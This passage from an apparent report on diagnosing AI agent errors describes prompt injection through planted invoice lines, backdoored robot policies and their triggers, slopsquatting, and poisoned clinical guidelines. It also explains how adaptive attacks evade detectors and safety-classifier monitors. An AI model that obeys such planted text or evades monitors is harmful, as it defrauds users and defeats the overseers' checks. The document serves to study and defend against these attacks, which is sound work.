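Language models can show a related failure. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced one in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of the same multiple-choice questions, and trained a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers A questions and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. At first, the model responded as each character about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions,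 because the model now always responded as Alice. Rewarding B questions instead had the opposite effect.

The questions were identical, so the model still had the knowledge it needed. Because Barzdukas and colleagues planted the two characters, their experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. It also shows that adding training data for one kind of case can fix that kind and make another worse. A one-factor test that changes only the label in front of a question would reveal the problem immediately.

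The purchasing agent could have learned the wrong goal in a similar way. Suppose the verified account was also the newest in every training record with several accounts. "Pay the verified account" and "pay the newest account" would then have earned the same reward. To find out which rule the agent learned, the investigator can create records in which the newest account is unverified, change nothing else and run the agent several times on each. If it reliably pays the newest account, it has not learned to look for verification. But the newest account may also have been at the top of every list, so the investigator should reverse the order and see whether the agent chooses by date or by position.

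## Testing for an adversary

An agent that has learned to pay the newest bank account on a supplier's record will do so whether a clerk added the account by mistake or a fraudster added it to collect the money. Only the second payment is an adversarial error, but the agent sees the same record and acts the same way in both cases, so its behaviour can rarely prove an attack.

To call an error adversarial is to claim that a particular input, or a change to the model, caused it, and that somebody chose that input or change to cause the error. Replays can test the claim about cause. Evidence of purpose has to come mostly from records of who wrote what, and from who stood to gain.

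### Where the input came from

The strongest evidence is usually a difference between what the agent read and what the genuine author wrote. If the supplier's own copy of the invoice has no line about a change of banks, somebody added that line on the way. An investigator can ask the same question about everything else that shaped the decision:

| What shaped the decision | Who could have altered it | What to check |
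|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The supplier, or anyone able to send or intercept its email | The sender's address and the supplier's own copy |
| Supplier's record | Staff with editing rights, or an intruder using their login | The history of changes |
| Agent's memory | Anyone whose text the agent has summarised | The original wording behind each note |
| Tool output | The tool's operator, or anyone who can write to the data it returns | A repeat of the call, and the edit history of the data |
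| Task instructions | The company's own developers | The version history |
| Model | Its developer, or anyone who contributed training data | Whether the file matches the developer's release, and where the training data came from |

Provenance is most useful when each piece of text has one identifiable author. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a test in which an attacker hid an instruction in product reviews so that a language model summarising them would report poor quality. Because the shop knew which user had posted each review, finding the contaminated reviews also identified the accounts that posted them.

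Access does not prove intent, however, since an honest bookkeeper can mistype an account number. The form of the text can help show intent. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for white text on a white page, or for a line addressed to AI software instead of the clerk who would normally read it.

With a backdoor, the input may contain nothing suspicious. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoored robot policies, describes a real robot arm that was instructed to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife when an eggplant was on the table. Whoever left the eggplant there could have been innocent, because the attacker had acted earlier, by tampering with the demonstrations used to train the robot. The investigator therefore has to trace the model's history rather than find out how the eggplant got there.

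### The removal test

In the removal test, the investigator replays an episode without a suspected piece of input. Suppose the purchasing agent pays the wrong account in 18 of 20 replays with the original invoice, but in none of 20 replays after the investigator deletes the line about the new bank. The error evidently depends on that line.

The removal test needs a control because the extra text alone could cause the error, as in HalluWorld's test with a true notice board. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) pairs attacks with harmless look-alikes. One look-alike keeps the attack's layout, greeting and signature but only announces that a meeting has moved to Friday. If the agent still pays the wrong account after reading a message like that, the layout caused the error rather than the instruction.

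The opposite mistake is to clear a passage that did cause the error. If the false account number appears in both the invoice and the covering email, the error can remain when either one is deleted, so neither appears to be the cause. *ActGuard* (2026), a tool that audits an agent's actions before they take effect, merges passages with nearly the same meaning for this reason. An attacker can also split one instruction across several passages, as in the reviews test, where it ran across three consecutive reviews. The investigator should therefore delete suspected passages together first, then one at a time.

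The agent's own reasoning can also carry the instruction, since by the time it pays, it may have written there that the supplier has changed banks. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found that cleaning the outside text may not be enough, because the agent can pick up the attack again from its earlier reasoning. Their system blanks out all the reasoning that followed the suspicious passage. A removal test should do the same, or it may wrongly conclude that the passage did not cause the payment.

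Replays that start from the beginning can also diverge early, as Yagubyan's repeated runs did. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by holding the earlier history fixed. At each step, the replayed agent receives the original run's actions and results, except for the text under test, and produces only the next action.

A fuller version of the test also varies the user's request. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses four kinds of replay, in which the request is either present or masked and the tool output is either original or cleaned. If the agent sends the payment even with the user's request masked, but stops doing so once the invoice is cleaned, the invoice alone was enough to cause the payment.

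For the robot, the investigator would remove the eggplant. If the arm then reaches for the carrot, the eggplant contributed to the error, but an unfamiliar object can also confuse a robot that nobody has tampered with. As a control, the investigator can replace the eggplant with several other objects that are just as unfamiliar. Ordinary confusion should produce errors that vary with the object. A backdoor is more likely if only the eggplant causes errors and the arm reaches for the knife every time.

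Some attacks can't be tested by removing the adversary's input. KataGo's opponent beat it with legal moves, and without those moves there would be no game. The nearest equivalent is to substitute another opponent and see whether KataGo makes the same blunder.

### Tools that trace an action to a passage

An agent's input may contain hundreds of passages, too many to delete by hand. Tracing tools automate the search. The one by Kim, Parmar and colleagues scores each part *X* of the input by how much less likely the action becomes without it:

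Δ(*X*) = ln *P*(action | full input) − ln *P*(action | input without *X*)

Suppose the payment to the false account has a probability of 0.90 given the full input, 0.01 without the planted line and 0.80 without the user's request. The planted line scores ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5, and the request scores ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12. The tool divides each score by the length of the action in tokens, so that long and short actions are comparable, and treats the action as suspicious when an outside passage scores higher than the request.

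Weak support from the user's request doesn't by itself indicate an attack, because an agent can also take an unsupported action by mistake. Kim, Parmar and colleagues therefore look for a passage outside the request that stands out. No passage should stand out for the invented account number, because that number appears nowhere in the input.

The calculation needs the probability of an action, which many commercial models don't provide. CausalArmor gets it from a smaller stand-in model. This uses little enough compute to run before every risky action, but it measures which passage would have influenced the stand-in, so an investigator should confirm the result with replays of the real agent.

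AttriGuard does not need probabilities. It rewrites outside text to weaken anything that might act as an instruction while keeping the facts, then checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. Keeping the facts is an advantage over deleting the text, because an agent with no invoice could not pay at all. No ready-made attack succeeded against AttriGuard across four language models and two benchmarks. The defence roughly doubled token use, and the agents completed about 3% less of their ordinary work.

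He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from those that only change the arguments to a tool the agent would have used anyway. The planted text is an attack of the second kind, so a tracing method has to compare the tools' arguments as well as their names.

Other tools work only after something has gone wrong. *TracLLM* (2025) starts from a wrong answer, which a user, a fact-checker or a developer may have reported, and searches a long input for the texts that led to it. *AttnTrace* (2025) extends this to an agent's memory. In one test, the attack planted three malicious texts in the memory of an agent that handles health records. The agent retrieved 50 texts at a time, and the tool traced the agent's malicious actions to the planted texts with high precision and recall.

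All of these tests included malicious text to find. A real investigation may involve none, but a tool that ranks passages by influence will still rank one first. *PIShield* (2025) notes that such tools depend on an earlier finding that malicious text influenced the output. If the purchasing agent took its number from the wrong box on a genuine invoice, a tracing tool should point to that box, but this would not be proof of tampering.

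#### Influence and authority

The same problem affects correct actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the payment, because the agent can't pay without the account number. But the user chose Alice, and the tool has no authority to replace her with Mallory. A test of influence may give a strong result whether the output supplies Alice's account number or redirects the payment to Mallory.

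In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same and only the source of one necessary value changed, from the user to a legitimate tool. They scored the action with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure. In all 24 cases, the action looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool, whichever of two scoring models they used.

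The score contained some information about attacks. Unauthorised actions, such as a payment to Mallory, scored worse on average than authorised ones that relied on a tool. But the harmless change of source moved the score about twice as far as the change of recipient. With the threshold set high enough to clear every authorised action, one scoring model caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions and the other caught 18.

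Replay-based tracing had trouble with these cases too. AttriGuard blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It lets an action through automatically if the replay with weakened text produces exactly the same call, which happened for 57.5% of the unauthorised actions and 29.2% of the authorised ones. Its later, stricter check blocked unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones, but fewer of the unauthorised actions reached it.

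When agents ran complete tasks with conflicting text in the input, AttriGuard still reduced the number of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. A guardrail can be useful even if it blocks some legitimate actions, particularly if the agent can try again. But an investigator who treats each block as proof of an attack would accuse many innocent suppliers.

The investigator must therefore separately establish what each source had the authority to decide. The company might have instructed the purchasing agent to take the account only from the supplier's record. An invoice line that changes the account then exceeds the invoice's authority, whoever wrote it. If the company instead told the agent to pay whatever account the invoice gives, the agent followed its instructions. The defence by He and colleagues excludes such cases because an attacker can exploit them without steering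 the agent away from its task. The payment may still be fraudulent, but only the invoice's history can show that.

### Motive, fragility and recurrence

*AgentDrift* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as at least one action that serves the attacker instead of the user. It is therefore useful evidence of an attack if the wrong action benefited someone, especially someone who had access to the input. With payments, the investigator can ask the bank who holds the account. A random string in the format of an international account number has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing the check-digit test, and most strings that pass don't match any account. If a wrong payment reaches an open account held by someone who emailed the company the week before, the system is unlikely to have invented the account number at random.

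An error that benefits someone is not necessarily an attack, though. An agent that confuses two suppliers will enrich one of them by accident. An attack may also have no beneficiary, since some attackers only want the system to fail. One of the backdoors in the TMT study, for example, is meant only to make a robot abandon its task.

Fragility is weaker evidence. If a tiny change to an input flips the decision, an attacker may have searched for that change, but ordinary inputs near the boundary between two answers are fragile too. Having the unaltered original helps. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean images with altered copies and tracked how the difference between them grew through the layers of a classifier. They first used harmless changes to set a limit on how much each layer normally enlarges a difference. Attacks exceeded the limit in at least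 one layer in 87.5% of pairs, compared with 3.6% for harmless crops, flips and noise. An investigator with the scan the agent read, the supplier's own file and access to the model's internals could make a similar comparison.

Recurrence is also ambiguous, because a generalisation failure repeats as reliably as an attack. To distinguish the two, developers can look at what the repeated errors have in common. If the agent misreads every invoice in a certain layout, whoever sends it, the layout is the likely cause. If the errors involve many layouts but the money always reaches the same two accounts, an attack is much more likely. It also suggests an attack if someone seems to search for a new weakness after developers fix the old one, as KataGo's attackers did successfully after each defence.

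### Telling an attack from a harmless shift

All of this takes time, so a company would like a detector to raise the alarm automatically. But most detectors measure how unusual something is, and harmless changes are unusual too. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how serious this problem is.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test batches of images instead of single ones. They compare each new batch with a reference set of clean images, using the internal features that a classifier computes. One of their measures is the spread of a batch, which with their choice of similarity function is

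*V* = 1 − (average similarity between two different images in the batch)

The test statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the reference set and the new batch. To decide whether the difference is too large, the method pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and checks how often a random split gives a difference at least as big. A second measure is how much each image's features move when random noise is added to the image. Attacked images often lie close to a boundary between categories, so their features tend to be less stable.

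Such a test detects any change that affects these quantities, whether or not an attacker caused it. To see how much this matters, Zhou, Tian and colleagues compared attacked images with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs in the same ten categories as the classifier's training data. In batches of 50, the measure of spread separated attacked batches from harmless ones with an AUC of 1.0000, and the noise measure did so with an AUC of 0.9996. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless batches, both measures detected more than 99% of the attacked ones.

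This shows that an attack and a natural shift can leave different statistical traces, but the natural shift was very mild. The tests should flag about 5% of batches when nothing has changed, and at their normal thresholds they flagged only 8% and 10% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches. They barely distinguished the new photographs from the old ones, so separating attacked images from the new photographs was not much harder than separating them from the old ones.

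Every image in the attacked batches was also an attack. When only a fifth of the images in a batch of 50 were attacks, the two measures combined flagged 35% of batches. In another test, the attacks were stronger but made up only one image in twenty, and even batches of 1,000 raised an alarm only 40% of the time. This kind of test would be unlikely to catch a fraudster who sends one false invoice among hundreds.

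#### Backdoored robots on unfamiliar tasks

The TMT study used a much larger natural shift. It simulated a robot arm with ten household tasks. The most relevant backdoor, GoBA, makes the robot pick up a particular box and carry it off whenever the box is in view, instead of doing what the user asked. The researchers tested each detector twice. In one test, the detector trained on harmless runs of all ten tasks. In the other, it trained on three tasks and then monitored the remaining seven.

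| Detector | AUC, all tasks familiar | AUC, unfamiliar tasks | Attacked runs flagged, familiar and unfamiliar | Harmless runs flagged, familiar and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.972 | 0.189 | 85.8% and 0.6% | 3.4% and 37.4% |
| LogpZO | 0.985 | 0.138 | 99.6% and 0.3% | 11.6% and 41.4% |
| STRIP | 0.949 | 0.940 | 80.4% and 4.0% | 3.0% and 0% |
| TMT | 0.996 | 0.983 | 95.4% and 83.4% | 0.6% and 8.6% |

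Random network distillation (RND) trains a small network to copy the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on data like the training data and poor elsewhere, so the copying error can be used to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Here the input was the robot's state. A new task makes the arm move in new ways, which raises the error even without an attack. The GoBA attack, by contrast, consists of normal-looking movements in which the arm approaches an object, grips it and carries it.

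This explains why RND's AUC fell, but not why it fell to 0.189, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When a harmless run was paired with an attacked one, RND scored the harmless run as stranger about 81% of the time. One possible reason is that the attack makes the robot do much the same thing whatever its task. Carrying a box may resemble the three familiar tasks more closely than some of the seven new ones do.

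TMT monitors the robot's model instead of the robot's movements. One part learns what the model's internal representation of its input looks like in harmless runs, and the other learns how that representation normally changes from one layer to the next. On familiar tasks, the first part alone flagged 95.4% of attacked runs and the second alone flagged 88.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, the first flagged 0.6% and the second flagged 83.4%.

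So the second part accounts for nearly all of TMT's success on new tasks. A plausible explanation is that the contents of the representation depend heavily on the task, whereas how a layer transforms them depends more on the model's weights. A new task would then change the contents but leave the transformation roughly as it was, while the backdoor would disturb the transformation in any task. The experiment doesn't directly test this explanation.

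TMT also had an advantage over the other detectors, which learned only from harmless runs. To choose which pair of layers to watch, it uses a run on a familiar task that its own scores have marked as a probable attack. No person labels that run, but if the mark is right, TMT has been tuned on an example of the active backdoor before it is tested on the new tasks. Its false alarms also rose fourteenfold on those tasks, an increase not reflected in its nearly unchanged AUC.

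STRIP, which alters the input in various ways and measures how the model's predictions respond, has a worse problem that its steady AUC of 0.940 does not reveal. On new tasks it still generally ranked attacked runs above harmless ones, but the scores had shifted relative to its threshold, so it flagged only 4% of the attacks.

RND also failed with two other simulated robot policies, scoring an AUC of 0.29 on unfamiliar tasks with each. On the real arm, however, both RND and TMT caught every attacked run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms. The real-arm tasks all involved picking up an object and placing it somewhere, so perhaps the new tasks differed less from the old ones than in simulation.

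The two studies are therefore compatible. Statistics can separate attacks from a harmless shift if the shift is small, or if the detector measures something that the attack disturbs and the shift does not. An investigator can check the first condition by running the detector on known harmless cases from the new situation. If it flags many of them, an alarm there is weak evidence of an attack. Resetting the threshold may help. Yun and colleagues' detector also flagged too many images after severe harmless shifts, and setting a new threshold on clean images from the changed conditions brought its false alarms back to about 5%. But this requires images known to be clean, and it doesn't help if the detector ranks harmless runs above attacked ones.

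### Attackers who know the detector

The attacks discussed so far were not designed with the detectors in mind. An attacker can also alter the quantity that a detector measures, sometimes unintentionally. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor for models that score text for harmful content. The monitor tracked recent scores and raised an alarm when their distribution departed from normal. It worked well on artificial shifts, with valid detections in 694 of 800 tests.

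Leong then used 22 harmful texts whose endings an attack had optimised so that one classifier would score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 settings. A successful attack gives a harmful text the score of a harmless one, so a monitor that uses only scores cannot detect the attack. All 40 settings reused the same 22 texts, and the software cut off the endings of four, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

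The same monitor's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on harmless text from a wider mix of sources, including code and creative writing. An investigator who relied on it would have received more alerts about ordinary changes in traffic than about successful attacks.

A second classifier can help, because the attack was not designed for it. A monitor on another model, Llama Guard, detected the 22 texts in 14 of the 40 settings, because that model scored them as more dangerous, not less. Comparing the two models' scores directly worked better. In a separate test, it flagged 37 of 49 attacked texts that the first classifier had passed as safe. But when an attacker knew about the comparison and had access to both models, both scores ended below the alarm level for 11 of 20 texts.

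In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published detectors of adversarial images by designing attacks with the detectors in mind. In 2022 Florian Tramèr gave a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Suppose a classifier and its detector together resist any change up to size *ε*, meaning that they either classify an altered image correctly or reject it. If an attacker alters an image by at most *ε*/2, we can search everything within *ε*/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the clean original, which the detector accepts, is within that distance. Any image it finds is within *ε* of the original, so the classifier must label it correctly.

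The resulting classifier resists changes of size *ε*/2 without rejecting any inputs. The search would be far too slow to run in practice, but a detector that worked as well as the strongest claims would still imply a breakthrough in robust classification. Researchers have found robust classification extremely hard, so such claims deserve suspicion.

Recent detectors vary in how well they withstand attacks designed to evade them. The detector by Yun and colleagues had an AUC above 0.99 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. When the attack was also designed to lower the detector's score, it fooled the classifier and escaped detection on more than three quarters of images, at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones. A similar attack on USAD reduced detection in batches of ten from 100% to 82% and made no difference in batches of 50, but USAD caught only 45% of batches of 50 under another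 attack that took the detector into account. On the model Gemini 2.5, AttriGuard let through 6.6% of attacks designed with full knowledge of it, compared with 29.5% to 82% for the other defences tested.

How much investigators can trust a clean result from a detector therefore depends on what the attacker knew. If the purchasing agent's detector is a well-known product that any fraudster could buy and practise against, a clean result is weak evidence that the suspicious invoice isn't adversarial. Investigators have an advantage over live monitors because they choose their tests after the attacker has finished the invoice. They can score the logged episode with a detector the company never used, or delete passages in combinations the attacker could not have planned for.

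## Combining the tests into a diagnosis

Investigators who choose their tests after the event can also choose the order. It makes sense to start with whatever may soon disappear, such as logs and money that a bank can still recall, and then to run tests that take little effort before those that take more.

A diagnosis should answer three questions separately: whether the action lacked support in the agent's evidence (hallucination), whether unfamiliarity caused the error (generalisation failure), and whether someone set out to cause it (adversarial error). Each answer can be yes, no or unknown, and more than one can be yes. An investigator who wants a single label is likely to stop at the first yes. If a fraudster had planted text in an invoice with a strange layout, for example, that investigator might blame the layout and never look for the fraudster.

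### The procedure in order

1. Preserve the run. Save the logs, the memory, the model version and a copy of the environment before anyone changes the agent. Ask the bank to hold any money it can still recall.
2. Confirm that there was an error. Work out the right action independently, using only what the agent could have known, and rule out bad luck, broken tools, missing instructions and faulty graders.
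3. Find the first error from which the agent did not recover. Restart the run just before it, substitute the right action and see whether the later errors disappear.
4. Replay the step unchanged, at least 20 times if possible, to estimate how often the error occurs.
5. Check support. Decide which source takes precedence, list what the action presupposes and look for each item in the agent's input.
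6. Check origin. Find out who wrote each part of the input and who could have altered the model. Replay the step without any suspicious part, then with a harmless substitute.
7. Check familiarity. Measure how unusual the case is, compare the agent's error rate on equally unusual cases, and return one feature at a time to normal.
8. Write down the three answers, with the evidence for each.
9. Choose a repair and test it on cases that played no part in its design. Rewording, repeated sampling and probes can help with the choice.

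The origin test comes before the familiarity test because people delete emails and a fraudster may try again, whereas a strange layout will still be there next week. The table gives a standard for each answer.

| Question | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the action lack support? | At least one presupposition has no support | Every presupposition has support | Part of the input is missing, or nobody has decided which source takes precedence |
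| Did unfamiliarity cause the error? | The case is unusual, and a familiar version removes the error | The error is as common in a familiar version | The only evidence is a distance score |
| Did someone set out to cause it? | The error depends on something that a person chose or altered, and there is evidence of purpose | Everything the error depends on has an innocent origin | The origin of some part is missing, or the only evidence is a detector's score |

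"No" is often the hardest answer to justify. It isn't enough that a detector raised no alarm, because every detector misses some cases. An "unknown" is useful if the investigator also notes which record or test would settle the question, since the company can then start keeping that record.

### Eight possible diagnoses

If none of the answers is unknown, there are eight possible combinations.

| Lacked support? | Unfamiliarity? | Someone's doing? | Example |
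|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The agent pays a familiar bill three weeks early, and the company loses some interest |
| Yes | No | No | The agent invents an account number on a familiar invoice |
| No | Yes | No | The agent can't read a new layout, says so and leaves a genuine bill unpaid |
| No | No | Yes | The agent obeys planted text, and its instructions were to pay whatever account the invoice gives |
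| Yes | Yes | No | The agent takes a number from the wrong box on an unfamiliar invoice |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent obeys planted text, although its instructions were to trust only the supplier's record |
| No | Yes | Yes | A saboteur sends bills in a format chosen to baffle the agent, which stops work and reports the problem |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | KataGo, lured into a strange ring position, rates its chance of winning at 99% |

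The early payment in the first row is an ordinary error. The agent had the due date, the invoice was familiar and nobody interfered, but it made a poor choice. A tool that checks outputs against evidence would find nothing wrong, so the error isn't a hallucination, even though a language model made it.

The two rows with planted text involve the same fraud and the same loss, and differ only in the company's instructions. But in the fourth row the company has to change its policy, because an agent that followed the policy perfectly would still have paid the fraudster.

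One unknown answer leaves two candidate rows, and two unknown answers leave four. A repair that would work for all the remaining candidates is then a better choice than guessing between them.

### The purchasing agent

The three wrong payments from the start should give different results on these tests:

| Test | Invented number | Misread invoice | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the agent's whole input for the wrong number | Absent | Present, in another box | Present, in the planted line |
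| Compare the invoice with the supplier's own copy | They match | They match | One line differs |
| Replay with the same details in a familiar layout | Errors continue at the same rate | Errors stop | Errors continue if the line is still there |
| Replay without the suspicious line | There is no such line | There is no such line | Errors stop |
| Ask the bank who holds the account | Probably nobody | Whoever owns the number in that box, if it is an account number at all | The fraudster or an accomplice |

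The first two tests need no replays and are usually enough to separate the three cases. If the wrong number is nowhere in the input, the agent probably invented it. If it is there, the supplier's copy of the invoice should show whether somebody added it. The replays then test whether the suspected cause produced the error.

An absent account number doesn't quite prove that the agent was guessing, because a model with a backdoor could carry the attacker's number in its weights. Repeated replays help distinguish the two, since a guess will often vary between replays, whereas a backdoor would probably send the money to the same account whenever the trigger was present.

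### How much an alarm proves

A company with thousands of runs will usually start a diagnosis from an alarm, and most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose attackers interfere with one robot run in 1,000. On unfamiliar tasks, the backdoor monitor in *TMT* flagged 83.43% of runs under the GoBA attack and 8.57% of harmless runs. At those rates, in a million runs it would flag about 834 of the 1,000 attacked runs and about 85,600 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Just under 1% of the flagged runs would be attacks.

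On familiar tasks the detection rate was 95.4% and the false-alarm rate was 0.6%, which would raise that chance to about 14%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the lower false-alarm rate. With the higher detection rate alone, the chance would still be about 1.1%.

The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

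The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the alarm supports a diagnosis of attack. For the unfamiliar tasks it is 83.43/8.57, or about 9.7. The odds before the alarm are 1 to 999, so the odds afterwards are about 0.0097. If a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 20 is also positive, the odds rise to 0.195, a probability of 0.195/1.195, or about 16%.

#### When the tests are not independent

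Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two tests are independent both among attacked runs and among harmless ones. Two detectors that both react to unfamiliar scenes tend to raise false alarms on the same runs. Suppose the second test flags 60% of attacks and 3% of harmless runs, which gives the ratio of 20. If, among runs the first test has already flagged, it still flags 60% of attacks but 30% of harmless runs, its ratio there is 60/30 = 2, and the chance of an attack when both tests flag a run is about 2% instead of 16%.

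Dependence can also help when the tests rarely make the same mistake. If the second test flags only 1% of the harmless runs that the first has flagged, its ratio is 60 and the chance rises to about 37%. To find out which situation applies, the investigator can collect harmless runs that the first test flagged and count how many the second also flags. A provenance check is a good second test because an unfamiliar scene should have little effect on whether an invoice matches the supplier's copy.

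#### Starting from a failure

An investigator usually starts with a failed run rather than a random one. If every attacked run fails but only 5% of harmless runs do, failure has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of attack. A failed run that raises an alarm would then have a 16% chance of having been attacked, provided that the monitor is no more likely to flag harmless failures than harmless successes.

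That may not be true. *TMT* counts every run without a trigger as harmless, even if the robot fails its task, so the 8.57% is an average over successes and failures. If the monitor flagged 30% of harmless failures, the chance of an attack would be only about 5%. The company should measure the false-alarm rate on harmless runs that failed.

Small tests can also make an alarm seem like stronger evidence of an attack than it is. Against another attack, DropVLA, the monitor caught 73.6% of triggered runs and flagged no harmless ones. If its false-alarm rate were really zero, every alarm would prove an attack. The GoBA rates are whole multiples of 1/350, which suggests that the test had 350 harmless runs. If the DropVLA test had the same number, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.85%, and at that rate an alarm would mean only an 8% chance of attack.

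### Invented package names

Some cases need two labels because one party exploits another's mistake. When a language model writes a program, it often tells the developer to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Sometimes the package does not exist. An attacker can collect names that models tend to invent, register malicious packages under them and wait for someone to install them on a model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. If a coding agent installs the package by itself, the attacker's code may run in the agent's environment (*PackMonitor*, 2026).

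Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often this opening appears. The study gave five models nearly 40,000 programming prompts each, half for Python and half for JavaScript, and checked suspect names against the live registries. It counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Using the same prompts, Spracklen and colleagues had earlier found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models from 2024 and 21.7% for open-source models.

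Newer models have replaced most of the five, and Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. About 2% to 3% of mentions were invented on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, compared with about 5% on questions written by a language model. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) reports a rate near zero for six models on 189 realistic tasks. To get more errors, its researchers added 100 stress-test prompts, some of which asked for libraries with names like "pyzenith".

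Attackers exploit few of the invented names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 were registered within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but others may have come from researchers or from defenders trying to block an attack. A list of the 104 names that all five models invented was accidentally public for most of that time, yet those names were no more likely to be registered than the rest. However, the comparison was too small to detect anything less than a rise from about 1% to 10.5%. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

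#### Two errors and two dates

Suppose a coding agent makes up a package name and installs a malicious package published under that name, which then steals a password. Making up the name was a hallucination, which nobody set out to cause. Installing the package was an adversarial error, because someone had put it there to exploit such mistakes. Whether unfamiliar input also played a part is often unknown. Churilov tentatively suggests that machine-written prompts may produce more errors because they differ more from the training data.

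A removal test separates the hallucination from the attack. The investigator removes the malicious package from a copy of the registry and replays the run. The agent should still request the same hallucinated name, but the installation will fail and the password will be safe.

The investigator should also compare the date the package first appeared with the date the model suggested it. If the package came later, the model invented the name. If it came earlier, the model may have learned the name or made up one that happened to be taken. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invent already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. An existence check alone would pass all of these.

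Some code that appears to invent a package is correct. A Python program that needs the package PyYAML imports it as "yaml", so a checker that looks up "yaml" as a package name may wrongly report a hallucination. Churilov's earlier versions made this kind of mistake. Every model's measured hallucination rate fell by about a fifth after the mistake was corrected and the registry checks were rerun.

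An attack can also corrupt the repair for hallucination. Spracklen and colleagues have proposed training models to stop inventing package names, using the registry to check which names are real. They acknowledge that if an attacker registers an invented name first, the training would treat the malicious package as a correct answer.

### Planted clinical details

With package names, the attacker exploits something the model has invented, whereas with planted clinical details the model builds on a false statement it was given. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested this by putting fabricated details into patient descriptions. The test used 300 descriptions and six models, according to the AI vendor Respan, and each description contained exactly one false detail, such as a laboratory test that does not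 exist.

Omar and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the false detail. This happened in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

Later models were not necessarily better. Respan reports that a 2026 follow-up found a rate of 65% for GPT-5 under the default prompt, though that model is now old. A larger study by Omar and colleagues covered 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, the study found that safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones that used familiar clinical language.

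#### Repeating and elaborating

These errors are both adversarial errors and hallucinations only if the model goes beyond what it read. Suppose a note gives a patient's result on a made-up blood test. If the model copies the result into a summary, the error is only adversarial because the note supports the result, although querying the test might have been wiser. If the model explains what the result means and recommends a drug, the explanation is also a hallucination because nothing in the note or in medicine supports it.

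Whether the error counts as adversarial depends on how the detail got into the note. Researchers planted it in the experiment, but in a hospital it could be a doctor's typing error, so the investigator needs the note's edit history.

Unfamiliarity is harder to judge. The made-up test is new to the model, but the rest of the note may look like thousands of others, so the problem is closer to a missing fact than to a new kind of input. A distance score for the whole note could easily be low.

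A useful check here is to replay the case without the made-up medical test, and then with a real one in its place. Rewording the question would be a poor substitute, since every version would still contain the made-up test. If the model explains the real test correctly and the made-up one confidently, it tends to explain whatever it reads, and the hospital should expect the same response to honest mistakes.

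An attack on the evidence can produce a different diagnosis. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) describes a test of 500 simulated cases in which models choose between an authentic clinical guideline and a version the researchers altered. If a model has only the altered version and follows it faithfully, its advice is an adversarial error but not a hallucination. If it has both and follows the altered version even though that version is visibly less trustworthy, its advice may fail the check for support, depending on the rule for which source takes precedence.

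None of the three labels measures how much harm an error could do, so severity has to be graded separately. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, and sorted the errors by severity into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers. A made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol are both hallucinations, but a dentist who follows the made-up protocol could injure a patient.

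### Waymo's freeway closures

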